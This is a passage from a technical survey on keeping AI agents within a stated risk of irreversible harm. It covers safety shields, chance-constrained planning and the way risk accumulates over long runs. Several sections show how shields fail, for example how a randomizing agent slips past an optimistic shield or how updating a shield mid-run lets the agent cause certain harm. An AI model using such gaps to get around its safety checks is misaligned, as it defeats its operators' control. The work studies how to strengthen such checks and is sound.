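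The theorem applies to shields whose decisions depend only on the agent's past and present choices. It does not cover the shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which also requires the agent to declare how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield with information about only one path needs an assumption about the agent's behavior on the others. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would be as safe as possible on every other path, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would be as dangerous as possible.

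The optimistic shield keeps a running sum called the incurred risk. At each step, it calculates how much the agent's choice raises the chance of harm above the lowest achievable level, and multiplies this by the probability of reaching that point:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(\text{path to step } k)\,\big[Q(s_k, d_k) - V(s_k)\big].$$

Here $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step k. It may be a random mixture of actions, in which case Q is the average over the mixture. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum does not exceed the spare budget, which is the limit for the run minus the lowest achievable chance of harm at the start.

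In the example with two choices, the limit is 20% and the unavoidable risk is 10%, so the spare budget is 10 percentage points. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risky action. If it behaves safely afterwards, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 10% = 14.5%. The incurred risk is therefore 4.5 points, which is within the spare budget, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

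The pessimistic shield calculates how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous possible policy, which causes harm in 27.1% of runs. To get down to 20%, the agent has to be at least 7.1 points safer. If it tosses the coin and then does the worst it can, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 27.1% + 0.5 × 19% = 23.05%. This is only 4.05 points safer, so the shield blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the safe action. After that, the chance of harm is at most 19%, which is 8.1 points below 27.1%, so the shield allows any later action.

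Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the limit and that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. Each shield provides only a weak version of the other's guarantee. The optimistic shield ensures only that the agent's actions on the observed path are consistent with some safe policy, but the agent may be following a different policy.

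The same example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent tosses the coin for the first choice and always takes the second risky action. If it takes the first risk and no harm follows, that path has a probability of 0.45. The second action adds 9 points of risk, which the shield counts as 0.45 × 9 = 4.05, for a total of 8.55. If the agent plays safe on the first choice, the path has a probability of 0.5 and the total is 9. Both totals are within the spare 10 points, so the shield never intervenes, yet the true chance of harm is 23.05%. The shield misses this because each path accounts for only part of the risk and it never adds the parts together.

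A shield can stay within the limit by deducting each added risk in full from the spare budget, as in the running total described for soft suppression, instead of first multiplying it by the probability of the path. In the example, the coin toss would use 4.5 points and the second risky action another 9, so the shield would block the second action. However, this makes the shield less permissive. With the two servers, wiping a disk adds 100 points of risk on a budget of 50, so the shield would forbid it on both, although allowing it on one would be safe.

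### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. For the two servers, one saturated shield allows wiping only on A and another allows it only on B. A third allows wiping A with a probability of up to 30% and B with a probability of up to 70%, and any other split that adds up to 100% also gives a saturated shield. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and they suit different agents.

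One way to choose is to look at what the agent tends to do. The offline method builds a shield from logs of the agent's past behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry in the log, which consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. Provisionally allow that choice after that history.
3. Calculate the highest chance of harm that any agent could now cause with the shield in place.
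4. If this is within the limit, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Continue with the next entry.

Every shield the process produces is safe, and the shields approach a saturated one as the log grows. The order of the entries matters because a useless risk early in the log can leave too little of the risk budget for a valuable one later.

The online method needs no logs. It starts with the most cautious shield and updates it after each run, so the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow that choice in later runs.

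Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield during a run, so that the agent does not have to wait, can break the guarantee even though every shield involved is safe. Suppose the shield for the two servers starts each run in its most cautious state. An agent that reaches A proposes to wipe it, and the updated shield allows this because none of the risk budget has been assigned to B yet. In another run, an agent that reaches B gets permission in the same way. The agent can wipe whichever server it reaches, so harm is certain. To prevent this, the shield must divide the risk between the two servers before the coin toss.

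### How the shields compare in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four small simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery maps, and a power-management problem in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In each environment they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random.

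Harm was entirely avoidable in all four environments. When the lowest achievable risk is zero, every multiple of it is also zero, so the original δ-shield blocks every risky action, just as a classical zero-tolerance shield does. To fix this, Heck and colleagues added a version that limits how many percentage points of risk an action may add. The table shows results for the greedy agent. Each cell gives the chance of harm, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

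| Shield | Power management, 5% limit | Smaller drone map, 1% limit | Smaller drone map, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 24.0%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 47.9%, all | 0.1%, 21.1% | 24.0%, all |
| Offline, without memory | 4.4%, 84.4% | 0%, 20.8% | 5.4%, 23.9% |
| Offline | 5.0%, 84.8% | 1.0%, 21.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% |

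The additive δ-shield tended to block almost nothing or nearly everything. In the power-management problem it allowed every action, and the agent caused harm in 48% of runs, although the limit was 5%. The offline shield used the whole 5% and allowed 85% of actions, compared with 84% for the online shield and 77% for the classical shield.

The pessimistic shield allowed practically the same actions as the classical one throughout, so its guarantee was of little use. The optimistic shield was too lenient. On the smaller drone map, the greedy agent caused harm in about 16% of runs, although the limit was 1%.

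The benefit of the offline shield depended heavily on the limit. On the smaller drone map, it allowed 66% of the greedy agent's actions with a limit of 20%, compared with 21% for the classical shield. With a limit of 1%, which is closer to what one would want for irreversible harm, it allowed only 22%. But for the timid agent on the same map, a limit of 1% raised the share from 55% to 83%. The timid agent would have caused harm in only 1.4% of runs without any shield, so almost all the actions it chose fitted within the limit. A small risk budget therefore seems most useful for an agent that is already fairly careful.

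The offline shield also needs a log that resembles what the agent will do. For the random agent on the smaller drone map, it was no more permissive than the classical shield, even with a limit of 20% and a log of a million steps. This is probably because the shield allows a risky choice only after a history that appears exactly in the log, and a random agent rarely repeats a long history. A version that uses only the current state allowed 81% of the random agent's actions instead of 72%. But this version was much worse than the full one for the greedy agent on the same map, because it does not track whether the agent has already taken a risk.

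Computing time was not a problem at this scale. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But the largest environment had only 87,000 states, and Heck and colleagues assumed that the shield had a complete and correct model of each environment.

### Shields in the hundred tasks

In the hundred-task example, a classical shield blocks every quick action because each has some chance of causing irreversible harm. The agent gains nothing over the slow baseline and leaves the whole 1% budget unused. The original δ-shield also blocks every quick action for any δ above zero, since the slow action has no risk.

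A limit on each action gives very different results depending on where one sets it:

| Limit on each action | Quick actions allowed | Gain | Chance of harm over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 98 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 98 | 98 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 6.4% |

A limit of 0.1% per action, a tenth of the 1% budget, still lets the agent take more than two and a half times the total risk it is supposed to take. Setting the limit at 1% has the same effect, because it blocks the same two tasks. A limit of 0.01% keeps the agent within the budget, but this depends on the number of tasks. With 200 tasks in the same proportions, it would allow 160 quick actions, with a 1.6% total chance of harm.

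The optimistic shield does better here, provided the agent does not choose at random. The tasks come in a fixed order, so there is only one path without harm, and the shield accounts for every choice that matters. The incurred risk therefore equals the chance of harm so far. If the tasks come in order of increasing risk, the shield allows the 80 safest quick actions and two of those with a 0.1% risk, for a gain of 82 and a 0.995% chance of harm.

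If the agent instead picks the quick action at random in 90% of cases, the same shield never intervenes, and the chance of harm is 5.80%, the same as with no shield. The number of possible paths multiplies with every task, and after 80 tasks even the most likely path has a probability of only about 0.02%. The incurred risk hardly grows from then on, although the riskiest tasks are still to come. If the shield counted each risk in full, it would block the quick action from the 84th task onwards and keep the chance of harm below 1%.

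Even a shield that counts risk correctly can waste the budget, because it judges actions in the order they arrive. Suppose the agent never chooses at random and the riskiest tasks come first. The shield blocks the two 2% risks, since either would exceed the budget, and then allows the first ten 0.1% risks. That leaves less than 0.005 percentage points of risk in the budget, which is too little for any of the 80 safest quick actions. The agent gains 10 units instead of 82, for the same 1% risk.

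## Chance-constrained optimisation: planning within a stated risk

A shield that checks actions one at a time can use up the risk budget on actions that gain little. Chance-constrained optimisation avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once, so the risk goes where it gains the most.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft flying a family from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passengers want to spend a few minutes over a scenic area on the way. They accept a 1% chance of missing one of their goals, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Each kind of failure has its own risk budget, stated as a number that anyone affected can read and object to.

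Planners for MDPs more often subtract a large penalty for failure. Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee any limit on the probability of failure. For example, a penalty of 1,000 units stops an agent from taking a 1% risk to gain 5 units, but not to gain 20. The total risk then depends on which opportunities come up. With a chance constraint, the limit stays fixed and the planner calculates how large a gain justifies each risk.

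### Origins

Chance-constrained optimisation comes from operations research. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) requires a plan to satisfy each condition with a stated probability, rather than in every possible case. From 1970, Prékopa developed the theory of joint constraints, which set one probability for satisfying all the conditions together.

In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams (2008) consider the joint chance constraint more natural for the person in charge of a system. Geibel and Wysotzki applied chance constraints to MDPs in 2005, with a reinforcement learning method that limits the probability of entering an error state.

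### The chance-constrained MDP

For a run of T steps with rewards R and risk budget Δ, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\pi}(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_T) \le \Delta.$$

To check the constraint, the planner needs the execution risk, which is the probability of harm from now until the end of the run if the agent follows a given policy. Let r(s) be the chance of harm in state s. Khonji gives a recursion for the execution risk ρ, which starts at the last step, where it equals r(s), and works backwards:

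$$\rho_t(s) = r(s) + \big(1 - r(s)\big) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_t(s))\; \rho_{t+1}(s').$$

Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of failing where it stands. If it survives, it is equally likely to reach rough ground, where the execution risk is 4%, or flat ground, where it is zero. The rover's overall execution risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%, slightly below the 3% the union bound gives.

The V values used to build shields are the lowest execution risks any policy can achieve. Here ρ is the risk of the policy the agent will follow, so the planner doesn't have to assume the agent will later act as safely as possible.

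The constraint applies only to the execution risk at the start. A policy may lead to a state with an execution risk of 30%, provided this is rare enough. If the agent reaches that state in 2% of runs and is otherwise safe, the total risk is 0.6%.

The same form covers problems where failure means not reaching a goal. Khonji notes that if every state other than the goal counts as a failure at the final step, a risk budget of 5% requires the agent to reach the goal in at least 95% of runs.

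### Dividing the risk among steps

One way to handle a joint constraint is to give each step i its own limit δᵢ and require that

$$\Pr(H_i) \le \delta_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i \le \Delta.$$

By the union bound, any plan that meets all these limits also meets the joint constraint, though it may be somewhat more cautious than necessary. Earlier methods gave every step the same limit, Δ/T. Ono and colleagues instead let the planner choose the limits along with the plan, an approach they call risk allocation.

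In one example, a racing driver wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at the corner but not on the straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

If the car's position has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, a limit of δ requires a margin of

$$m(\delta) = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1 - \delta),$$

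where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 1 metre and the car passes ten points, one of them at the corner. An equal division allows a 0.01% risk at each point, which requires a margin of 3.72 metres everywhere. If the driver allows 0.001% at each of the nine points on the straight, 0.091% remains for the corner. The margin at the corner falls to 3.12 metres, while the margin on the straight rises to 4.26 metres and costs no time.

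An optimised division of the risk budget among steps can never be worse than an equal one, because the equal division is among the options. It is better whenever a little extra risk would be worth more at one step than at another under the equal division. At the best division, moving a little risk from one step to another gains nothing. The value of a small increase in the budget at that point, per unit of probability, is called the budget's shadow price.

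Ono and Williams find a good division of the risk by repeated adjustment. Their algorithm starts with equal limits and computes the best plan. Some steps will not use their whole limit, as on the straight, where the car has no reason to go near the wall. The algorithm lowers those limits, gives the freed risk to the steps where the limit does affect the plan, and computes a new plan. The new plan is never worse than the old one, because the old one still satisfies the new limits. The algorithm stops when the limit affects the plan at no step, in which case the plan is optimal, or at every step, in which case a better division may still exist.

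Ono and Williams prove that finding the best division of the risk budget is a convex problem if the system responds linearly to the controls, the errors are normally distributed, the cost is convex and the budget is at most 50%. In a convex problem, any division that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so slower methods can find the optimum reliably.

### The budget in the hundred tasks

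In the hundred tasks, every quick action gains 1 unit, so the planner should take the least risky ones first. All 80 actions with a 0.01% risk use 0.8 percentage points of the 1% budget. The remaining 0.2 points pay for two of the 18 actions with a 0.1% risk. The agent takes the slow action in the other 18 tasks. It gains 82 units, and the chance of irreversible harm is

$$1 - 0.9999^{80} \times 0.999^{2} \approx 0.995\%.$$

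The result does not depend on the order of the tasks. Soft suppression gained only about 72 units for almost the same risk. A shield that counted risk correctly gained between 10 and 82 units, depending on which tasks came first.

An equal division does nearly as well here, but only because the 0.01% risk it allows for each task happens to be just enough for the 80 safest quick actions. If those actions each had a risk of 0.011%, an equal division would forbid all of them and the agent would gain nothing. An optimised division would still allow all 80 and one more, for a gain of 81.

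The planner can also calculate the gain under a different budget. Raising the budget from 1% to 2.6% would increase the gain from 82 units to 98. The last two units would require a budget of 6.4%. Whoever sets the budget can use these figures to decide whether clearing 16 more databases is worth an extra 1.6 percentage points of risk.

### History and randomness

Under a joint constraint, the best action can depend on what has already happened as well as on the current state. Suppose the harm event is the leak of a particular document. Once the document has leaked, the agent can't change the probability of that event, so the constraint no longer affects its choices. An agent in an otherwise identical situation that hasn't leaked the document still has to be careful. A policy based only on the current state can't treat the two cases differently unless the state records the leak. The optimal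 plan may therefore break a constraint more freely once it has been broken, which is one reason to question this kind of objective.

Random choices can help when taking an action every time would exceed the risk budget. If the only valuable action has a 2% chance of harm and the budget is 1%, a policy without randomness must avoid it. By tossing a coin, the agent can take it half of the time and use exactly 1%. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy picks each of two actions half of the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A classical shield would block the costly action. A method that subtracts costs from the budget would also miss this policy, because any run that includes the costly action exceeds 0.5.

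### Finding the best policy exactly

Schmid and colleagues developed a method that finds the optimum without the union bound. It uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and computes the best choice in each state. Dynamic programming normally requires future rewards and risks to depend only on the current state and action, but the joint constraint depends on the whole run.

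Their solution is to add one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1, changes to 0 if harm occurs, and then stays at 0. Its final value shows whether the constraint held throughout the run, so the planner needs no other information about the past.

The method then puts a price λ on harm and finds the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda \Pr(\text{harm}).$$

With the extra bit, this is an ordinary MDP in which the agent receives a penalty of λ once, at the end of the run, if the bit is 0. If λ is zero, the agent ignores the risk. Schmid and colleagues prove that raising λ never makes the optimal policy less safe, so the planner can find the right value by bisection. It tries the midpoint of a range and keeps the upper half if the resulting policy is too risky, or the lower half if it is safe enough. Before searching, the planner checks whether the policy with the highest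 reward already fits the risk budget, in which case it uses that policy, and whether even the safest policy exceeds the budget, in which case the problem has no solution.

In the hundred-task example, suppose the agent learns of any harm only after the run, so it cannot react to it. Schmid and colleagues set the upper end of the search range by dividing the difference in reward between the most rewarding and the safest policies by the spare risk, which here gives 100/0.01 = 10,000. At risk penalties of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250, the best policy takes only the 80 safest quick actions, with a 0.797% chance of harm. At 625 it takes 98, with a 2.567% chance. The right penalty lies between 625 and 1,250, but no penalty in that range makes 82 quick actions the best choice. At about 1,017, taking 80 and taking 98 score equally, and at every other penalty in the range one of them is best.

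The last step is therefore to mix two policies. Before the run, the agent draws one of them at random and then follows it to the end. If the cautious policy has risk ρ₁ and the bolder one has risk ρ₂, the agent should draw the bolder one with probability

$$w = \frac{\Delta - \rho_1}{\rho_2 - \rho_1} = \frac{1 - 0.797}{2.567 - 0.797} \approx 0.115.$$

The overall chance of harm is exactly 1%, and the expected gain is 80 + 0.115 × 18 ≈ 82.07 units.

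An optimal mix never needs more than two policies. Each policy can be plotted as a point by its expected reward and its safety. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line between them, and every point on the outer edge of the resulting shape is either an original point or on a line between two of them. Schmid and colleagues also prove that each halving of the range searched for the penalty on risk halves the bound on how far the mixed policy can be from the optimum. In the hundred tasks, 20 halvings guarantee a result within 0.0024 units of the optimum.

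The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that moved at constant speed and was subject to random disturbances. The planner divided the area into a 50 × 50 grid and considered eight directions. With a required safety of 60%, it came within a millionth of the optimal objective value after 20 rounds. For larger problems, the dynamic programming takes the most computation because the planner repeats it in every round.

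Choosing between policies by lottery may be hard to accept. In 11.5% of runs, the agent in the hundred tasks follows a plan with a 2.6% chance of harm, well above the budget, and the chance is 1% only when averaged over the draw. The fixed plan gains almost as much here, 82 units instead of 82.07. In general, though, finding the best policy without randomness is much harder, and Khonji notes that the problem is computationally intractable in the worst case even for two steps.

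### Carrying the remaining budget

An optimal plan does not need a running total of past risks, because the planner has already decided how much risk to take in each state. A learning agent has no such plan yet, so it can treat the remaining risk budget as part of its state. This lets a shield enforce the limit while the agent learns how best to use the budget.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair each state s with an allowance q, which is the highest chance of harm the agent may still incur from there. The agent starts with the full budget. When it chooses an action a, it must also declare an allowance q(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

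$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from s′. The first condition keeps the average allowance from rising, and the second ensures that the agent can always stay within the allowance it has declared. If the agent chooses its actions at random, the sum also averages over them.

Suppose the agent has an allowance of 1% and takes an action with a 0.6% chance of immediate harm. Harm is certain in the harmful outcome, so that outcome needs an allowance of 100%, which uses 0.6 percentage points of the original 1%. If no harm occurs, the agent's new allowance is 0.4/0.994 ≈ 0.402%, rather than the 1% it started with.

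The declarations also solve the two-server problem, where a coin toss sends the agent to A or B and the risk of losing records is capped at 50%. Before the toss, the agent can declare an allowance of 100% at A and 0% at B. The shield can then let the agent wipe A but not B, and no longer has to predict what the agent would have done on the other path.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance keeps the overall risk within the limit, including policies the agent tries during training. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. The designers can therefore use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm without enforcing a separate constraint. In the hundred tasks, an agent trained this way could learn to save its allowance for the safest quick actions even if the riskiest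 tasks came first.

They tested the shield in six small simulations with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one of them, the agent had to reach the far side of a lava field without falling in, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six and reached nearly the maximum reward in all four grid worlds. It usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in the two lava simulations, where it had to find a safe detour. Two standard constrained learning methods seemed to learn the risk limits, but neither earned a high reward in every simulation. The main limitation is that the shield needs a correct model of everything that affects safety.

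ProSh, the method in *PROSH*, does not need such a model. It learns from experience to predict the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the remaining budget on average, the shield adds just enough of the safest action to bring it back. For example, if the budget is 1%, the proposed mixture would use 3% and the safest action uses 0.5%, the agent takes the safest action 80% of the time:

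$$0.2 \times 3\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 1\%.$$

ProSh limits expected cost, so it limits the probability of harm only if the cost counts harm events. If the predictions are wrong by at most ε and each step's costs count γ times as much as those of the step before, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 allows an excess of 0.02, twice a 1% budget. The proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only environments without randomness.

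In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh generally stayed within its budget on four, in some cases only after a short initial period. On the other two, which involved reaching a goal among hazards, it was safer than every alternative except one that earned almost no reward. The budgets allowed 5 or 10 units of cost per run, so the tests provide little evidence about harms that should almost never happen.

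### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel applied a chance constraint directly to irreversibility. Their agent explores an unknown environment and may receive an order to return at a random time. It needs one policy for exploring and another for getting home, and the constraint is

$$\Pr(\text{the agent can get home when recalled}) \ge 1 - \Delta.$$

The probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so the constraint requires a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows there is a way back, but not whether it is on the left or the right, and a wrong turn would trap it. A way back exists in either case, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

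Replacing the uncertainty with an average can also make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose a gate either always opens or never does, and both are equally likely. In a model that averages the two cases, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly get through. Its real chance of getting through is 50%, however often it tries.

The exact constraint is computationally hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter one. They use the average model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home. The method first finds the return policy with the best lower bound from every state, then uses those bounds to find the best exploration policy that meets the constraint. The agent repeats both steps after every move, as it learns more. The bound can be quite cautious. In one example, the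 estimated risk of getting stuck was twice the actual risk.

This was tested on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in entropy, which quantifies uncertainty.

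| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring 100% safety made exploration impossible. Here a risk budget worked better than ignoring the risk or allowing none. A constraint based on the average model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even when set at 98%. The proper constraint at that level increased the planning time per step from 1.6 to 5.9 seconds.

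*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that the method assumes the agent knows in advance how the observable features of a place determine what its actions will do there. The rover, for example, knew which slopes it could climb, though it did not know the height of every square.

Defining harm as being unable to return "home" removes the need to list possible harms beforehand. But this definition also counts harmless permanent changes, such as a correct payment, as harm. To allow these, "home" would have to include every acceptable state, and deciding which states are acceptable takes the same judgement as specifying a harm event.

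## How small risks add up over a long run

A limit that looks strict for a single step can be very loose for a whole run. Suppose each step has a chance p of irreversible harm, given that none has occurred yet. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through T with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of harm somewhere in the run is therefore

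$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

| Chance of harm per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Making the run ten times longer cancels out a tenfold cut in the risk per step. At 0.1% per step, harm becomes more likely than not after 693 steps. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run at 1%, the risk per step has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000), or about 0.001005%. Dividing the 1% budget equally among the steps, as the union bound suggests, gives 0.001%, which is only slightly stricter.

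The formula requires p to be the chance of harm given that the run has been safe so far. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) notes that this is a stronger guarantee than the usual one for a single step, which averages over all runs, including those that have already failed. With only the weaker guarantee, one has to use the union bound. Li also proves that if the stronger guarantee holds, dividing a budget equally among the steps gives the best certified chance of a safe run. But with a 1% budget, the certified chance is 99% if one step gets the whole budget and 99.005% if very many steps share it equally. That difference is trivial compared with what an agent can gain by taking risks where they are most useful.

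### Runs without a fixed end

For any p above zero, (1 − p)^T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so an agent that takes the same small risk at every step, forever, is certain to cause harm eventually. To keep the total risk of an endless run below a budget Δ, the allowances for the steps must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. An allowance of 0.1% divided by the step number shrinks too slowly. Its sum is only about 1.4% after a million steps, but it grows without limit.

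One schedule that works gives step t an allowance of

$$a_t = \frac{\Delta}{t(t+1)} = \Delta\left(\frac{1}{t}-\frac{1}{t+1}\right).$$

When we add these up, every term except the first cancels, so the total is exactly Δ. The allowed risk per step shrinks quickly. With a 1% budget, the first step gets 0.5%, the tenth 0.009%, the hundredth 0.0001% and the thousandth 0.000001%.

A gentler version starts lower and falls more slowly:

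$$a_t = \frac{\Delta\, m}{(m+t-1)(m+t)}.$$

After t steps, the schedule has released a fraction t/(m + t) of the risk budget, so it releases half in the first m steps. With m = 1,000 and a 1% budget, the allowance starts at 0.001% per step, then falls to a quarter of that after 1,000 steps and a hundredth of the starting value after 9,000.

An agent with a 1% risk budget can take at most 100 actions that each carry a 0.01% risk, however it spaces them out. If the agent that clears old databases runs indefinitely and cannot make its quick deletions any safer, it will eventually have to use the slow method every time.

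### Lifetimes, tasks and windows

Many operators would prefer a risk budget that renews itself, but an agent that fully uses a budget of 1% a day has a 97% chance of causing harm within a year. To keep the risk for the year at 1%, the daily budget would have to be about 0.0027%. For an agent that completes twenty tasks a day, a budget of 1% per task allows an 18% risk every day.

Whether it is reasonable to renew a risk budget depends on who or what is at risk. If the harm is the loss of one irreplaceable archive, renewing the budget only postpones the loss, and a budget for the archive's whole lifetime makes more sense. If each task puts a different customer's records at risk, a budget per task measures the risk each customer faces. The operator, however, faces the combined risk across customers. With 100 customers at an independent 1% risk each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of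 them loses their records.

A 1% daily risk budget that resets at midnight also lets an agent take a 1% risk just before midnight and another just after, for a total of nearly 2% within minutes. A rolling window, which counts all the risk taken in the past 24 hours, prevents this, but risk can still add up over the year.

The same arithmetic applies across agents. If a thousand independent agents each have a 1% risk budget, at least one will almost certainly cause harm. This is one reason Mohammadi and Bindschaedler keep a single account for a whole fleet. In their simulations, a fleet's losses were up to 48 times the limit when software checked each action separately.

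### A budget that refills gradually

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, combine a fixed budget with a renewable one. Their interval risk bound requires that, for every T up to the end of the run,

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \rho_0 + \delta T.$$

The risk bound has a fixed part, ρ₀, which is available from the start, and grows by δ with each step. Setting δ to zero gives an ordinary budget for one task. Setting ρ₀ to zero limits only the rate, such as one chance in a thousand per million steps. If δ is above zero, the bound eventually passes 100% and no longer limits anything.

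Huang and colleagues designed the bound for planners that look a few steps ahead, take one action, and then plan again. Such a planner can exceed its overall risk limit by applying the full limit again each time it replans. In their example, a racing car approaches two sharp curves. Taking either one fast carries a 10% risk of a crash, and the limit for both together is 10%. The planner decides to take the first curve fast and the second slowly, which stays within the limit. If the car survives the first curve, the planner applies the same 10% limit to what remains and decides to take the second one fast as well. The overall chance of a crash is then 19%.

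A planner that looks N steps ahead can put its whole risk budget on the first step every time it plans, so it may take N times the intended risk. A shield designed on the assumption that the agent will be careful later has the same problem.

Their solution is to carry the remaining budget from one plan to the next:

1. Find the best plan whose total risk fits the remaining budget. At every step, count both the chance of a collision and the chance of one during an emergency stop from there.
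2. Carry out only the first action, and deduct its share of the risk, including the risk of the emergency stop that might have to follow.
3. If no plan fits, brake until the vehicle has stopped.
4. Add δ to the budget and plan again.

The planner has already set aside part of its risk budget for an emergency stop, so it can always make one without exceeding the budget. Huang and colleagues prove that the method satisfies the interval risk bound if a plan exists at the start and the probabilities are right. They count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle then drives into it.

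They compared four planners in a simulated truck yard, where another vehicle turned left at a junction. The budget was 1% and each planner had 1,000 trials:

| Planner | Collisions | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never revises | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh limit each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, with optimistic assumptions about future observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Replans with a risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

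The planner with a risk budget used the whole 1%, and only the optimistic planner had a lower cost. The planner with a fresh limit was very safe here, but there was only one dangerous moment, so it could not use its limit twice.

A harder simulation with three trucks had a budget of one in a million. Huang and colleagues equate this to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in such yards. The planner with a risk budget had a 9.6% lower cost than the one with a fresh limit. No planner had a collision, but 1,000 trials are far too few to test a limit of one in a million.

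They also ran the method on a real truck among virtual obstacles, with a ρ₀ of one in 100,000 and a δ of one in a million. The truck replanned 20 times a second, so even this small δ raises the bound by about 7 percentage points an hour if the budget refills at every replan.

### From the remaining budget to the next action

Planning several steps ahead requires a good model of the future. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a simpler rule, which divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps left:

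$$\text{limit for the next action} = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}}.$$

A shield replaces any action whose cost exceeds this limit. In dense or quickly changing traffic, the method lowers the limit further.

Under this rule, the total cost can never exceed the budget as long as an action within the limit is always available, because each action's cost is at most an equal share of the remaining budget. Tomashevskiy's theorem also requires that the limits sum to no more than the budget. That condition can fail when the agent uses less than its limit, because later limits then rise, but the argument above still holds.

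In four driving simulations, each with four levels of changing traffic, the method cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. It was compared only with an agent that had no shield, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the budget rather than from having any shield. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or the edge of the road, not the probability of a collision.

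For irreversible harm, one would deduct each action's chance of harm from the risk budget when the agent takes it. In the hundred tasks, the rule allows all 80 of the safest quick actions and none of the others, whether the riskiest tasks come first or last. It gains 80 units, close to the optimum of 82, while a shield that only checked the running total gained as little as 10. The rule also does better than a fixed equal division, which gains nothing if the safest quick actions have a risk of 0.011% instead of 0.01%. Under Tomashevskiy's rule, the unused allowance carries over, and the agent gains 70 units if the safest tasks come first and 80 if the riskiest do.

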